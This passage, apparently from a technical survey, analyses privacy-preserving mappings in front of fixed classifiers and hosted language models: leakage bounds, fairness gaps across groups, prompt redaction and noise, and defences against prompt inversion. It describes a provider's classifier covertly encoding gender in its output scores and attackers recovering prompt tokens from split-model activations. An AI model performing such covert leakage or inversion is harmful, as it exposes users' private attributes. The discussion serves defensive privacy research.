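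Any approach that treats the classifier's output as harmless has a serious problem, because the provider decides what the output contains. In CelebA's training set, the smile label carries about 0.015 bits about gender. By Fano's inequality, scores that reveal gender 97.2% of the time carry at least 0.73 bits about gender. An owner who insists on exact scores has to reveal all of this information, even with the mapping that minimises I(X;Z).

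A local copy of the classifier can also reproduce the hidden message. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a network half the size of a leaking smile detector to imitate the detector's probabilities on unlabelled pictures. The copy's output revealed gender 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the original. If an owner used such a copy to train a mapping that preserves the scores, the mapping would preserve the message too.

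### Possible defences

The most direct defence is to keep only the label. If the phone sends a stock picture chosen by label alone, the hidden message describes the person in that picture, not Alice. But the phone must already know the label to choose the picture. If it instead sends a transformed picture that still shows Alice's gender, the classifier can encode her gender in its scores, even if the owner trained the mapping only to preserve labels.

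Users who run the classifier themselves can release the label and withhold the scores. The provider can then leak extra information only by changing some labels, which makes the classifier less accurate. Encrypted inference also helps, as long as the user keeps the decrypted output private.

Malekzadeh and colleagues consider several other defences, all with drawbacks. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful. Pruning, which sets the classifier's smallest parameters to zero, was unreliable. The private attribute often remained easy to infer with up to half of the parameters pruned, and heavier pruning also damaged the agreed task.

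Unusually uncertain scores might be a sign that a classifier is leaking information. In a test with three age groups, the scores had an average entropy of 0.48 bits for an ordinary classifier and 0.63 bits for a leaking one. But another leaking classifier's scores averaged only 0.28 bits and still revealed which of three race categories applied 81.4% of the time.

They also suggest that regulators query classifiers with pictures labelled for sensitive attributes. This could catch a provider that encodes gender in the outputs, but an auditor has to know which attributes to test, and some are hard to anticipate. For example, networks can predict race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts can barely do. The providers under investigation may also hold the best labelled data.

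### Requiring independence

*Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) describes a trade-off between exact answers, which leak I(S;Y), and statistical independence of Z from S, which makes I(S;Z) = 0. By the lower limit above, both can hold only if Y is itself independent of S, in which case stock pictures achieve both. If the owner wants to keep a list of scores, the whole list must be independent of S, which is much less likely than independence of a label alone.

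When Y and S are related, independence costs answers. For two-valued Y and S that the input determines, Zhao and colleagues prove that the most an independent message can reveal about Y is

H(Y) − Δ · H(S)

where Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates of one answer. For the sisters, Δ is 0.3 and the limit is 0.811 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.511 bits. (The same formula limits the accuracy of a classifier that must give both groups each answer equally often.)

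With the deployed classifier, independence requires the app to call both sisters distracted equally often. The phone could report three-quarters of the sister's distracted frames as attentive, or a third of Alice's attentive frames as distracted. Either way, 15% of all answers change, which is the minimum possible but still a lot for hiding only 0.091 bits.

The phone also needs the driver's identity. If it has only the label and alters it at fixed rates, it can narrow the gap between the sisters, but closing the gap completely would make the message useless.

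With more labels, knowing S is not always necessary. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) studies mappings that take only Y as input, in the zero-leak case of the privacy funnel. It shows that a message can be informative about Y and independent of S exactly when the columns of the table p(s|y) are linearly dependent, which is always true if Y has more possible values than S.

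In their example, S has two values and Y has four. The first value of S has an overall probability of 0.4625, but its probability is 0.3 when Y = 1 and 0.8 when Y = 2. One message tells the receiver that Y is 1 with probability 0.675 and 2 with probability 0.325. The receiver's belief about S doesn't change, because

0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625

Two other messages mix different pairs of values in the same way. A linear program finds the best combination, which reveals 0.906 of the 1.75 bits in Y and nothing about S. But a deployed classifier that returns one label can't represent such a mixture. If the phone sends a stock picture with the more likely label each time, 28% of the answers are wrong.

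Rassouli and Gündüz prove that, for correlated Gaussian variables, a mapping that takes only Y as input can't produce an output that is both useful and independent of S, though a mapping that also takes S as input can.

### The bottleneck under perfect privacy

Independence from S does not limit what else the message reveals. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, therefore impose both requirements:

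maximise I(Y;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0

A useful solution exists if some shift in the probabilities of the inputs changes the distribution of Y but not that of S. (The condition in the paper is stricter, and the paper's own test case fails it despite having a useful solution.)

When R is large enough not to matter, a linear program solves the problem. For smaller R, Zhong and colleagues replace the limit on I(X;Z) with a penalty weight β and minimise β I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), while keeping independence as a strict condition. If the classifier is deterministic, there may be no β that singles out the desired limit.

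They then treat the message frequencies p(z) and the mapping k(z|x) as two separate blocks of unknowns. Two sets of linear equations link them:

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) k(z|x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x|s) k(z|x) for every s

The first makes the frequencies consistent with the mapping, and the second makes each message equally likely for every value of S. The objective also splits in two:

β I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) = −(1−β) H(Z) + [H(Z|Y) − β H(Z|X)]

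The first part depends only on the frequencies, and the part in brackets depends on the mapping. This suits the alternating direction method of multipliers, which improves one block at a time and penalises violations of the linking equations. Each round has three steps:

1. Hold the mapping fixed and choose the frequencies that minimise their part of the objective plus the penalties.
2. Hold the frequencies fixed and choose the mapping in the same way, with an extra penalty for moving far from the previous mapping.
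3. Shrink the multipliers on the linking equations slightly, then adjust them in proportion to the remaining violations.

The shrinking in step 3 helps to prove that the method converges, but it can leave a small violation at the end, so the proof guarantees only approximate independence. The proof doesn't guarantee a global optimum, and it assumes that every message's probability stays above some positive minimum for every input throughout the run.

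The numerical test uses one synthetic distribution. X has four equally likely values in two pairs, and S reveals only which pair X belongs to. One of Y's two values has probability 0.4 for the first member and 0.2 for the second member of the first pair, and 0.3 and 0.1 for those of the second pair. With two possible messages, the phone can reveal whether X is the first or second member of its pair without revealing the pair. This message carries 0.027 of the 0.035 nats of information that X contains about Y.

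Zhong and colleagues report that their method revealed slightly less about Y than three ordinary bottleneck algorithms did at tighter limits on I(X;Z). The computed amount of information it leaked about S stayed at the level of rounding error. At most settings, the ordinary algorithms leaked about as much about S as they revealed about Y.

The example favours the method, because the best two-valued message about Y is the same with or without the privacy requirement. At the loosest limit, requiring independence therefore doesn't reduce what the receiver learns about Y. The method also needs the complete joint distribution of S, X and Y, which nobody has for pictures of drivers. Like the standard bottleneck, it assumes an ideal decoder rather than a fixed classifier.

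## Are some people served worse or exposed more than others?

A mapping can treat groups of people unequally by keeping the classifier's answer less often for one group than for another, or by revealing more about that group's members. It can also lead to unfair decisions even if it keeps every answer and hides everything else. A single figure for fidelity or I(X;Z) shows none of this, because both are averages over everyone who might send an input.

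### Callers who speak the rarer language

Suppose a telephone service routes calls using a deterministic classifier that detects whether the caller speaks English or Spanish. Nine callers in ten speak English. Each caller's phone replaces the caller's voice with a stock recording, chosen by the mapping that is best under the KL-fidelity objective at β = 1.

At β = 1, the earlier equation for a deterministic classifier becomes, for each label,

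q/(1−q) = [P/(1−P)] exp{1/q}

As before, q is the probability of keeping the label and P is the share of messages that carry it. For English, P = 0.9 q_E + 0.1 (1 − q_S), where q_E and q_S are q for English and Spanish. Solving the two equations gives q_E = 0.976, q_S = 0.421 and P = 0.936. The service gets the right language for 98% of English speakers but only 42% of Spanish speakers. The overall rate of 92% of callers sounds acceptable but doesn't show this gap.

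The same caller's exposure is D(k(·|x)‖p), the term that this caller contributes to the average I(X;Z). It comes to 0.025 bits for an English speaker and 0.75 bits for a Spanish speaker, and the average over all callers is

0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.10 bits

Spanish speakers reveal 30 times as much as English speakers and usually reach the wrong line. When the phone does send a Spanish recording, the receiver's probability that the caller speaks Spanish rises from 10% to 66%.

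This happens because the objective indirectly weights people by how common they are. A caller's own frequency p(x) multiplies both the fidelity loss and the penalty, so it cancels when we solve for that caller's k(z|x), but it still affects p(z), the frequency of each message. Most callers speak English, so English recordings are common and each one reveals little. A Spanish recording is unusual and reveals more, so the mapping limits the information revealed by sending English recordings for most Spanish speakers. If the two languages were equally common, both groups would keep their label 78% of the time and reveal 0.24 bits, as in the earlier two-label example. If only 1% of callers spoke Spanish, Spanish speakers would keep their label 23% of the time and reveal 1.08 bits.

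Wang and colleagues saw the first half of this effect in an experiment with news texts. A classifier sorted posts into four topics, and they computed the best mapping for altering its output. They then removed posts from one topic until its share fell from 20% to 1%, and recomputed the mapping. The new mapping was less likely to return that topic, whatever the classifier's original output. They had expected this because the topic was "no longer 'important'". The experiment altered outputs rather than inputs, but for a deterministic classifier the two problems lead to the same kind of equation. They show the result only as a heat map, without giving the size of the drop, and they did not measure how much the mapping revealed about each topic.

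### When a rare class is a social group

The class and the group nearly coincide for language, but they need not in Alice's app. Suppose every driver is distracted in one frame out of ten. At β = 1, the app would miss 58% of distracted frames, which is dangerous, but it would miss the same share for every driver. Even a small minority loses no more than other groups if its members get the same mix of answers.

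Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the sisters share a car equally, and the classifier labels Alice distracted in 10% of her frames and her sister in 40% of hers. At β = 1, the best mapping keeps 92% of "attentive" labels and 59% of "distracted" ones, so it keeps Alice's label in 89% of her frames and her sister's in 79%. The sister also reveals 0.25 bits per frame, about twice as much as Alice.

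All this assumes stock inputs and the exact best mapping. A learned mapping may also fail for people who look unlike most of its training data. Few published studies seem to measure such failures. Three from 2025 and 2026 do so for related techniques, but none tests a bottleneck mapping in front of a deployed classifier.

The closest study is about image compression. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) examined nine neural compressors, which minimise distortion plus a weighted penalty on the number of bits, much like the Lagrangian here. They compressed faces from four racial groups, then used classifiers to check whether features such as skin type, eye shape and hair type survived. At low bit rates, African faces gradually became lighter, while faces from the other groups changed less. Standard pixel-based distortion scores did not reveal this difference because they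 were almost identical across groups. The diffusion-based compressors showed severe skin-type bias and the one based on a generative adversarial network did not, so the bias also depends on the compressor's design. Training on a racially balanced set of faces reduced the bias in only some cases.

Qiu and colleagues trace the bias to two sources. Human annotators confirmed that compression altered people's features, but the classifiers used to check for these changes also made more errors for some skin colours when pictures were blurred. The second source matters for obfuscation too, because a deployed classifier could also make more errors for some skin colours when pictures are transformed.

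Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of disguising faces, from pixelation to generated replacement faces, in *FairDeFace*. They called a method biased if its success rate for one group fell too far below its rate for another, with tolerances from 2% to 20%. Against ArcFace, a face recognition model, four of the seven methods protected Black men less well than other groups in both datasets used for this comparison. Against Face++, a commercial system, the generative methods were more often biased against white people. Which group is most exposed therefore depends on the recognition system the attacker uses.

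They also compared attributes before and after processing to test fidelity by group. After three generative methods processed a face, a classifier assigned it the same race as before only about half the time. The rates were lowest for Black men and women and highest for white women. Some methods produced nothing for certain photos because they could not find the face. Fawkes failed on 51% of the photos in one dataset, and Asian women and Black men were often worst affected. When a method fails this way, a phone has to send the raw picture or go without the service.

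*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, gives more reassuring results. The researchers tested 12 methods on 99,928 images, balanced by gender and with a much more even mix of ethnicities than the source datasets. They scored each method by comparing standard models' outputs on the original and disguised faces, so they needed no true labels. No method's overall score differed by more than 0.035 between men and women, or by more than 0.064 across seven ethnicities.

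I would not rely too heavily on those figures. The method with the largest range has an overall score of only 0.321, so the range is a fifth of its score. The score also combines privacy, image quality and preserved attributes, so a group with worse fidelity but better privacy can score the same as everyone else. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit any bias in the models that produce them.

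### Copying the classifier's mistakes

Equal fidelity does not make decisions fair, because a faithful mapping copies any bias in the deployed classifier. Suppose both sisters are distracted in 10% of frames, but the classifier misreads one sister's sunglasses and raises a false alarm in a third of her attentive frames, so that it flags 40% of her frames in total. A mapping with perfect fidelity preserves those false alarms. If she really is distracted in 40% of frames, the same outputs are correct, and changing them would remove warnings she needs. Fidelity is the same in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show whether the classifier is biased.

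Training a mapping on true labels can correct some of the classifier's errors, but the corrections may favour the groups with the most training data.

### Limiting what a message reveals about the group

Another approach is to hide each person's group, S, by limiting the information Z carries about it. Statistical parity compares the rates at which two groups receive a given decision. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove that a strictly increasing function of the gap between these rates can never exceed I(S;Z). Capping I(S;Z) therefore caps the gap for any algorithm that bases its decisions on Z.

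A simple version follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions is at least 2(a − b)² nats, where a and b are their probabilities of yes. Let the groups have shares π and 1 − π, and let Δ be the gap. Applying the inequality to each group's rate and the overall rate, then averaging over the groups, gives

Δ ≤ √( I(S;Z) / (2π(1−π)) )

For two groups of equal size, a leak of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 14 percentage points. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the limit rises to 24 points. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, again because I(S;Z) is an average over everyone. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the leak must stay below 0.00125 nats for equal groups and 0.00045 nats for the 10% minority.

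Such a cap conflicts with fidelity whenever the classifier's outputs differ by group. A mapping that keeps every answer leaks at least I(S;Y), which is 0.063 nats for the sisters. A cap of 0.01 nats would require reducing the gap between them from 30 points to 14 or less. Since each sister drives half the time, the phone would have to change at least (0.30 − 0.14)/2, or 8%, of all answers. The cap does not ensure that the changed answers were wrong, so it could remove true alarms as well as false ones.

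Checking the cap with a simulated attacker is unreliable here too. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, testing representations by trying to predict S from them sometimes misclassified unfair ones as fair.

### Does removing detail make a classifier fairer?

Some researchers report that hiding irrelevant features also makes a classifier fairer. In *Interpretable Privacy for Deep Learning Inference*, Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues tested this for Cloak on a classifier that detects black hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. As Cloak suppressed more features, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier answered yes fell by 0.05. The gap in equal opportunity, which compares only men and women who do have black hair, fell by the same amount.

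This result covers only one classifier and one attribute. The improvement also requires changing some answers, at least 2.5% of them to narrow the first gap by 0.05 if men and women were equally common. Gaps can also shrink because a classifier gets worse, and they vanish if it gives everyone the same answer. Even a perfect classifier would have the first gap if black hair is more common among the men in the dataset than among the women.

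Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, offer a reason why compression might help. Their encoder turns a record X into a string of bits Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and S together. The training objective is

E[−log P(X|Z,S)] + β H(Z)

where P is the decoder's probability for the original record. Because the decoder already has S, any bits that Z spends on S are wasted, and a penalty on the length of the code pushes them out. In symbols,

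I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S)

so reducing I(X;Z) while keeping what the decoder lacks, I(X;Z|S), reduces the leak about S.

They tested this on synthetic images and on three sets of records: the US census, criminal histories and health insurance claims. On all four, stronger compression made it harder for an auditing network to infer S. On the census records, they measured how far women's codes lay from those of the nearest men, relative to the typical distance between any two people's codes. Compression reduced this by 30%, while a similar measure for high and low incomes fell by only 8%. On the census and criminal records, compression also narrowed the gaps in decision rates and false positive rates, but lost some accuracy.

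The argument depends on giving S to the decoder. A deployed classifier has no separate input for S, so the message itself may have to carry S for the classifier to give its usual answer. The most compressed message that keeps every answer is a stock picture chosen by label, which reproduces the gap between the sisters exactly. Compression removes group information that the answer doesn't need, but it keeps the disparity because the disparity is in the answer.

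### What an owner could optimise instead

One remedy for unequal service is to require a minimum fidelity for each group: minimise I(X;Z) subject to a fidelity loss of at most b in every group. With a multiplier w for each group, the optimality condition becomes

k(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp{w r(x,z)/β}

so a group that falls short gets a larger w, which works like a smaller β for its members. The owner can adjust w during training in the same way as β for a leak budget.

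If no one knows what b should be, the owner can minimise the largest group loss plus β I(X;Z). *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* (Gronowski, Paul and colleagues, 2022) describes this family of worst-group methods as group distributionally robust optimisation. For the KL-fidelity objective, the problem stays convex because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

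The table shows the effects of these changes in the telephone example. It compares the original mapping at β = 1 with three others: one computed as if the two languages were equally common, one that minimises the worst group's loss plus the same penalty, and one that keeps every label. All leaks are calculated for the real mix of callers.

| Mapping | Label kept, English | Label kept, Spanish | Leak, English, bits | Leak, Spanish, bits | Average leak, bits |
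|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 42% | 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 78% | 78% | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Worst group | 91% | 91% | 0.042 | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Exact answers | 100% | 100% | 0.152 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

Equal weights nearly double the fidelity for Spanish speakers and barely change their exposure, but they serve English speakers worse, and the share of wrong answers rises from 8% to 22%. The worst-group mapping serves both groups well, but it more than doubles what Spanish speakers reveal. In effect, it counts an error for a Spanish speaker about five times as heavily as one for an English speaker.

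When answers are not equally common, no choice of weights can make them accurate and also expose everyone equally. An English speaker can't reveal more than log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits on average, because at least 90% of the weight in p(z) comes from people like them. A Spanish speaker who gets the right answer every time reveals log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

If the service is supposed to learn the caller's language, it makes sense to penalise only the information Z carries about X beyond the label Y, which is I(X;Z|Y). This penalty is zero for both groups when stock recordings keep every label.

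Other conditional versions of the bottleneck aim at fair decisions. Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues both replace I(Y;Z) with I(Y;Z|S), the information about the answer that is not already in S. When Y and S are correlated, rewarding I(Y;Z) while penalising I(S;Z) pulls the mapping in opposite directions, and the conditional term avoids the conflict. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that their objective reduces to minimising

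I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z|S)

which takes only a small change to existing training code: the decoder receives S as well as Z.

With a fixed classifier, maximizing I(Y;Z|S) can fail one group completely. Suppose Alice and her sister are each distracted half the time, and the phone sends the correct stock picture for Alice and the opposite one for her sister. Then I(S;Z) is zero and I(Y;Z|S) is one bit, the best possible. A decoder given the driver's identity could recover every answer, but the deployed classifier doesn't receive it and would get all of the sister's frames wrong. Gupta and colleagues discuss this kind of interaction as a known ambiguity of the conditional term and justify their choice by its results, but they train new classifiers on Z. An owner with a fixed classifier needs to keep the output-to-output fidelity loss and compute it separately for each group.

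Equalised odds is a different standard, which requires that people with the same true label T get each decision at the same rate whatever their group. Gronowski and colleagues show that I(S;Ŷ|T) is at most I(S;Z|T), so limiting I(S;Z|T) limits violations of the standard. T must be the true label, because if the classifier's output Y replaces it, stock pictures make I(S;Z|Y) zero however biased the classifier is.

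In *SDP Methods for Sensitivity-Constrained Privacy Funnel and Information Bottleneck Problems*, Bu, Wang and Wornell (2021) explicitly cap this conditional leak. They replace mutual information with a quadratic approximation, which turns a non-convex problem into one that standard solvers can handle. The version with the conditional cap is accurate only when Z depends weakly on X. They tested it on records of criminal defendants, predicting reoffending from the charge, the number of prior crimes and the age group, with race as S. Tightening the cap smoothly traded predictive performance for a smaller gap in equal opportunity. An adversarial method appeared to do better, and Bu and colleagues attribute this to its use of more variables from the records.

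These group-based remedies need training examples labelled with S, and equalised odds also needs true labels. A single owner like Alice lacks this data and has little reason to collect it, so whoever trains one mapping for many people would have to apply the remedies.

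## Does the approach work for prompts sent to hosted language models?

A hosted language model runs on a company's servers and answers prompts sent over the internet. If the owner uses it as a classifier, the earlier theory still applies. Suppose Alice asks the model for a yes or no on whether a customer's complaint is urgent. The answer holds at most 1 bit, so her phone could replace the real complaint with a prewritten one that gets the same answer, but it would need to know that answer first.

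Now suppose she asks the model to write back to the customer. If the model chooses from 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a reply of 200 tokens can hold up to 3,000 bits. Real replies hold far less, because most strings of tokens are nonsense and some of the wording is random. But for exact fidelity, the message must still carry everything the reply reveals about the prompt. For a translation, that is nearly the whole prompt, since anyone who knows both languages can translate it back.

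The phone can get around this minimum by replacing the customer's name with a placeholder and putting the name back when the reply arrives. The minimum rests on the assumption that the final output depends on the raw input only through the message, which is no longer true if the phone edits the reply. This works for details the model only has to copy, but not for a diagnosis that changes what the reply should say.

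Fidelity also needs a different measure, because two equally good replies rarely match word for word. KL divergence would penalise changes in wording as well as in meaning, and estimating it requires token probabilities that a hosted service may not return. Researchers therefore use other models to judge whether two replies mean the same thing.

### Answers with only a few options

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* allows a rough comparison between short answers and free text. Its method starts with a heavily redacted prompt and restores personal details until the model can do the task. For multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, the model has to answer correctly five times out of five. For real chat prompts, the placeholders in the reply are filled in, and GPT-4o compares the result with the reply to the raw prompt.

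| Model | Details removed, multiple choice | Details removed, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.1% | 19.3% |

All nine models in the study tolerated more redaction on multiple-choice questions, as the theory suggests. But the two kinds of prompt also differed in subject, and the study kept only multiple-choice questions that every model always answered correctly. Some models may have seen those questions in training and so needed little of the text to answer them. The percentages also cover only the personal details that GPT-4o detected. The rest of a medical case stays in the prompt, even though naming one of five options takes only 2.3 bits of information.

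The search is a benchmark and can't protect anyone directly, because it requires the model's reply to the raw prompt for free text and the correct answer for multiple choice.

In *STAMP*, Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) add noise to the text instead. They represent each word as a direction in a 768-dimensional space, shift that direction at random, and send the word whose direction is now closest. They add more noise to names, places and numbers, and less to words that matter to the task. They tested this on existing classifiers trained on clean text, which is the fixed-classifier setting, but these were small models rather than hosted language models.

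| Task | Clean text | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG News) | 92% | 80% | 54% |
| Review rating (Yelp) | 58% | 56% | 36% |

All of these accuracies are even-numbered percentages, as they would be with 50 test texts, so small differences between them may mean little. For comparison, naming one of the four topics in AG News takes at most 2 bits.

The formal guarantee is very weak. It is a form of local differential privacy in which the allowed probability ratio between two words grows with the distance between them. The smallest ε in these tests is 50, so for two words at distance 1, the ratio can reach e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The actual protection may be much better, but only attacks can show how good it is. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested attacks on several text-rewriting methods and found that the same stated ε can mean very different levels of protection,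 because ε applies to each token in some methods and to larger units in others.

### Noise that the model can repair

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the prompt and relies on the hosted model to undo part of it. The user's device keeps each character with probability e^ε/(93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of 93 others. The model then repairs the text as well as it can and carries out the task. In the paper's example, the model recovers a garbled "correspondence" but turns the garbled name "Harlan" into "Halld".

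The experiments used medical records and Enron emails with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured utility by comparing summaries of the original and protected texts. The models recovered personal details at close to the theoretical rate for random strings, and other words much more often.

The method hides rare words, but some private words, such as "depression", are common enough for a model to repair easily. Repetition also weakens the protection, because each occurrence of a word gets fresh noise. At ε = 6, a six-letter name survives intact 29% of the time. If the name appears three times, a receiver who takes the most common character at each position recovers it at least 56% of the time.

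### PromptPET: four ways to change a prompt

Common words are enough to build a profile of someone. In *PromptPET*, Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) consider an honest-but-curious provider that sorts users into advertising categories. In their example, a 35-year-old in Mountain View with a recent diagnosis of depression asks for a therapist nearby. A model on the user's computer finds the sensitive details, and the system then has four ways to handle each one.

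| Action | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redact | Deletes the detail | The age becomes a blank |
| Abstract | Gives only a broader category | "Depression" becomes "Health" |
| Replace | Substitutes a false detail | Mountain View becomes Palo Alto |
| Noise | Keeps the detail and adds a decoy | The prompt also asks for a dentist |

With noise, the user's computer deletes the decoy's part of the reply before showing the rest.

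To score privacy, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write one advertising profile from the raw prompt and another from the altered one. The score is high if the second profile reveals little of what is in the first. Utility is the average of two measures: how similar the replies to the two prompts are in overall meaning, and how many of the original reply's claims remain in the second reply. A vaguer version of a claim gets half credit.

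The table shows the results for 2,182 real prompts when the system altered every detail it found. A score above 0.5 counts as high.

| Action | Private and useful | Useful but leaked | Private but not useful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 78.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Redact | 39.4% | 31.2% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| Abstract | 51.2% | 20.1% | 25.4% | 3.3% |
| Replace | 41.9% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
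| Noise | 73.7% | 17.9% | 7.4% | 1.0% |

About 11% of unaltered prompts already counted as private because they contained nothing to profile, so redaction raised the share of good outcomes by only 18 percentage points. Redaction also made a quarter of prompts useless, because people often include details that the answer depends on. Redacting the most important third of the details lowered the similarity of replies by 0.199, compared with 0.041 for the least important third.

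The 31% that still leaked must have come from text that the detector on the user's side didn't flag, since redaction deletes everything it flags. Yang and colleagues conclude that their detector, a model with 12 billion parameters, misses many weak or implicit signals. For example, a prompt with "depression" deleted may still mention a recent diagnosis and ask for a therapist. A detector that marks individual phrases will struggle with information spread across a whole request, especially if the provider has a stronger model. Even a better detector could not prevent every leak, because the provider can't recommend a therapist without learning that the user wants one. The results don't show how many of the leaks were avoidable.

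Noise scored best, but I think its score is misleading, because the original request stays in the prompt. The privacy score compares each label in the profile with the true one on a scale from −1 to 1, then averages within each category. If the provider correctly infers an interest in therapy (1) and also infers an interest in dentistry (perhaps −0.5), the average exposure is 0.25 and the privacy score is 0.75. That counts as a success even though the provider has inferred the true interest.

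With one real request and one decoy, the provider has at most 1 bit of uncertainty about which is real, and possibly none if it knows the template that combines them. Over many prompts, real interests will also recur more often than random decoys. Yang and colleagues leave attacks that combine several prompts to future work.

The full PromptPET system chooses an action for each detail, following rules that a language model wrote and refined. It succeeded on 73.8% of prompts, almost the same as noise alone, and it chose noise for 85% of details. It leaked on 17.5% of prompts. The system had altered details in all of these prompts, so Yang and colleagues attribute the leaks to context. That doesn't follow, because most of the alterations were noise, which leaves the original words readable to the provider. The system also adds a median of 11.6 seconds to each query, while the provider takes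 4.7 seconds to reply.

### Running the first layers on the user's device

Another approach is to send the provider numbers computed from the prompt instead of its words. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) run a model's first four layers on the user's device and send their output to the cloud, where the remaining layers run. The provider must share those first layers and accept their output, which an ordinary chat service does not do.

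For each token x_j, the device sends a list of numbers Z_j. In a prompt inversion attack, the receiver tries to recover the tokens from these lists. The defence adds a small network, called an adapter, after each layer on the device. It squeezes a token's numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA-2-7B) into a shorter list of length r and then expands them again. Training changes only the adapters and minimises

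E[−ln p(next token | Z)] + β E[Σ ln q(x_j | Z_j)]

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the second, q is a simulated attacker that guesses each token from the numbers at its own position. As in Olympus, training alternates between the attacker and the adapters. (Noorbakhsh and colleagues use weights λ and 1 − λ, so β = λ/(1 − λ). Their printed objective has the wrong sign on the leak term, but their training algorithm has the right one.)

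They present the second term as part of an upper bound on I(X;Z). Their lemma states that, for any attacker q,

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ln q(X|Z)] − E′[ln q(X|Z)]

where E′ averages over prompts and messages paired at random. This can't be right. If q ignores the message, the two averages are equal and the lemma gives a leak of zero, even for a device that sends the prompt unchanged. The proof drops a positive term in the wrong direction and actually yields a lower bound. As with other adversarial training, a weak attacker therefore makes the leak look too small.

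According to a second lemma, the leak about the whole prompt is at most the sum of the leaks about its tokens. The lemma fails when a prompt consists of two independent random bits and the message reveals only whether they are equal, because this message leaks one bit about the pair but nothing about either bit alone. Noorbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective covers only attackers who work token by token, and they leave attackers who use the whole sequence to future work.

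Their limit on an attacker's chance of recovering the whole prompt is (I(X;Z) + 1)/log₂ M, where M is the number of possible prompts. This follows from Fano's inequality if all prompts are equally likely, but real prompts are not. Language models can predict text only because some tokens are more likely than others. For 32-token prompts, the formula limits the attacker's chance to 0.2% when the message reveals nothing about the prompt, but if half of all users sent the same prompt, an attacker could guess it half the time.

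The last bound limits the leak per token to r times the number of bits in each number. With r = 256 and 16-bit numbers, the limit is 4,096 bits, far more than the 15 needed to identify one of 32,000 tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that adding a correction to the numbers hides nothing if the receiver can undo it. Shortening the list of numbers doesn't guarantee a loss of information either, because the shorter list can still be different for every token.

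The evidence for the defence therefore comes from its tests. The table shows the share of tokens that attackers recovered from LLaMA-2-7B with r = 256 and β = 1. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Text | New attacker, no defence | Training attacker | New attacker | Perplexity, before and after |
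|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 33.7, 90.1 |
| Medical | 88.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 25.9, 60.1 |
| Legal | 96.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 7.8, 11.9 |

The defence clearly makes tokens harder to recover, but more than half remain readable and predictions get noticeably worse. With β = 9 on medical text, the attacker used in training recovered 12.5% of tokens and a new attacker recovered 34.8%, so the training objective greatly understated the leak.

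This also affects the comparison with other defences. Noorbakhsh and colleagues say they used a new attacker for every method, but the figures for their own method match those from the training attacker. On airline reviews, the new attacker's recovery rate of 63.4% against the adapters is barely better than the 64.9% allowed by simple Laplace noise, which also has a lower perplexity of 75.2. On legal text, the adapters are still much better, with 53.8% recovery against 85.8% for the same noise, and lower perplexity.

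The claim that the adapters mainly protect sensitive words rests on unreliable evidence. At β = 9 and r = 512, attackers reportedly recovered 88–99% of common tokens and 54–58% of the rest. The overall recovery rate should therefore be at least 54%, but the reported rate at those settings never exceeds 45%. The examples also count "Gangrene" as protected when the attacker recovers "gangrene".

Even perfect adapters would leave the reply exposed to the provider. The provider's servers run the last layers and produce each word, so a provider that sees an answer about treating gangrene can tell what the user asked about.
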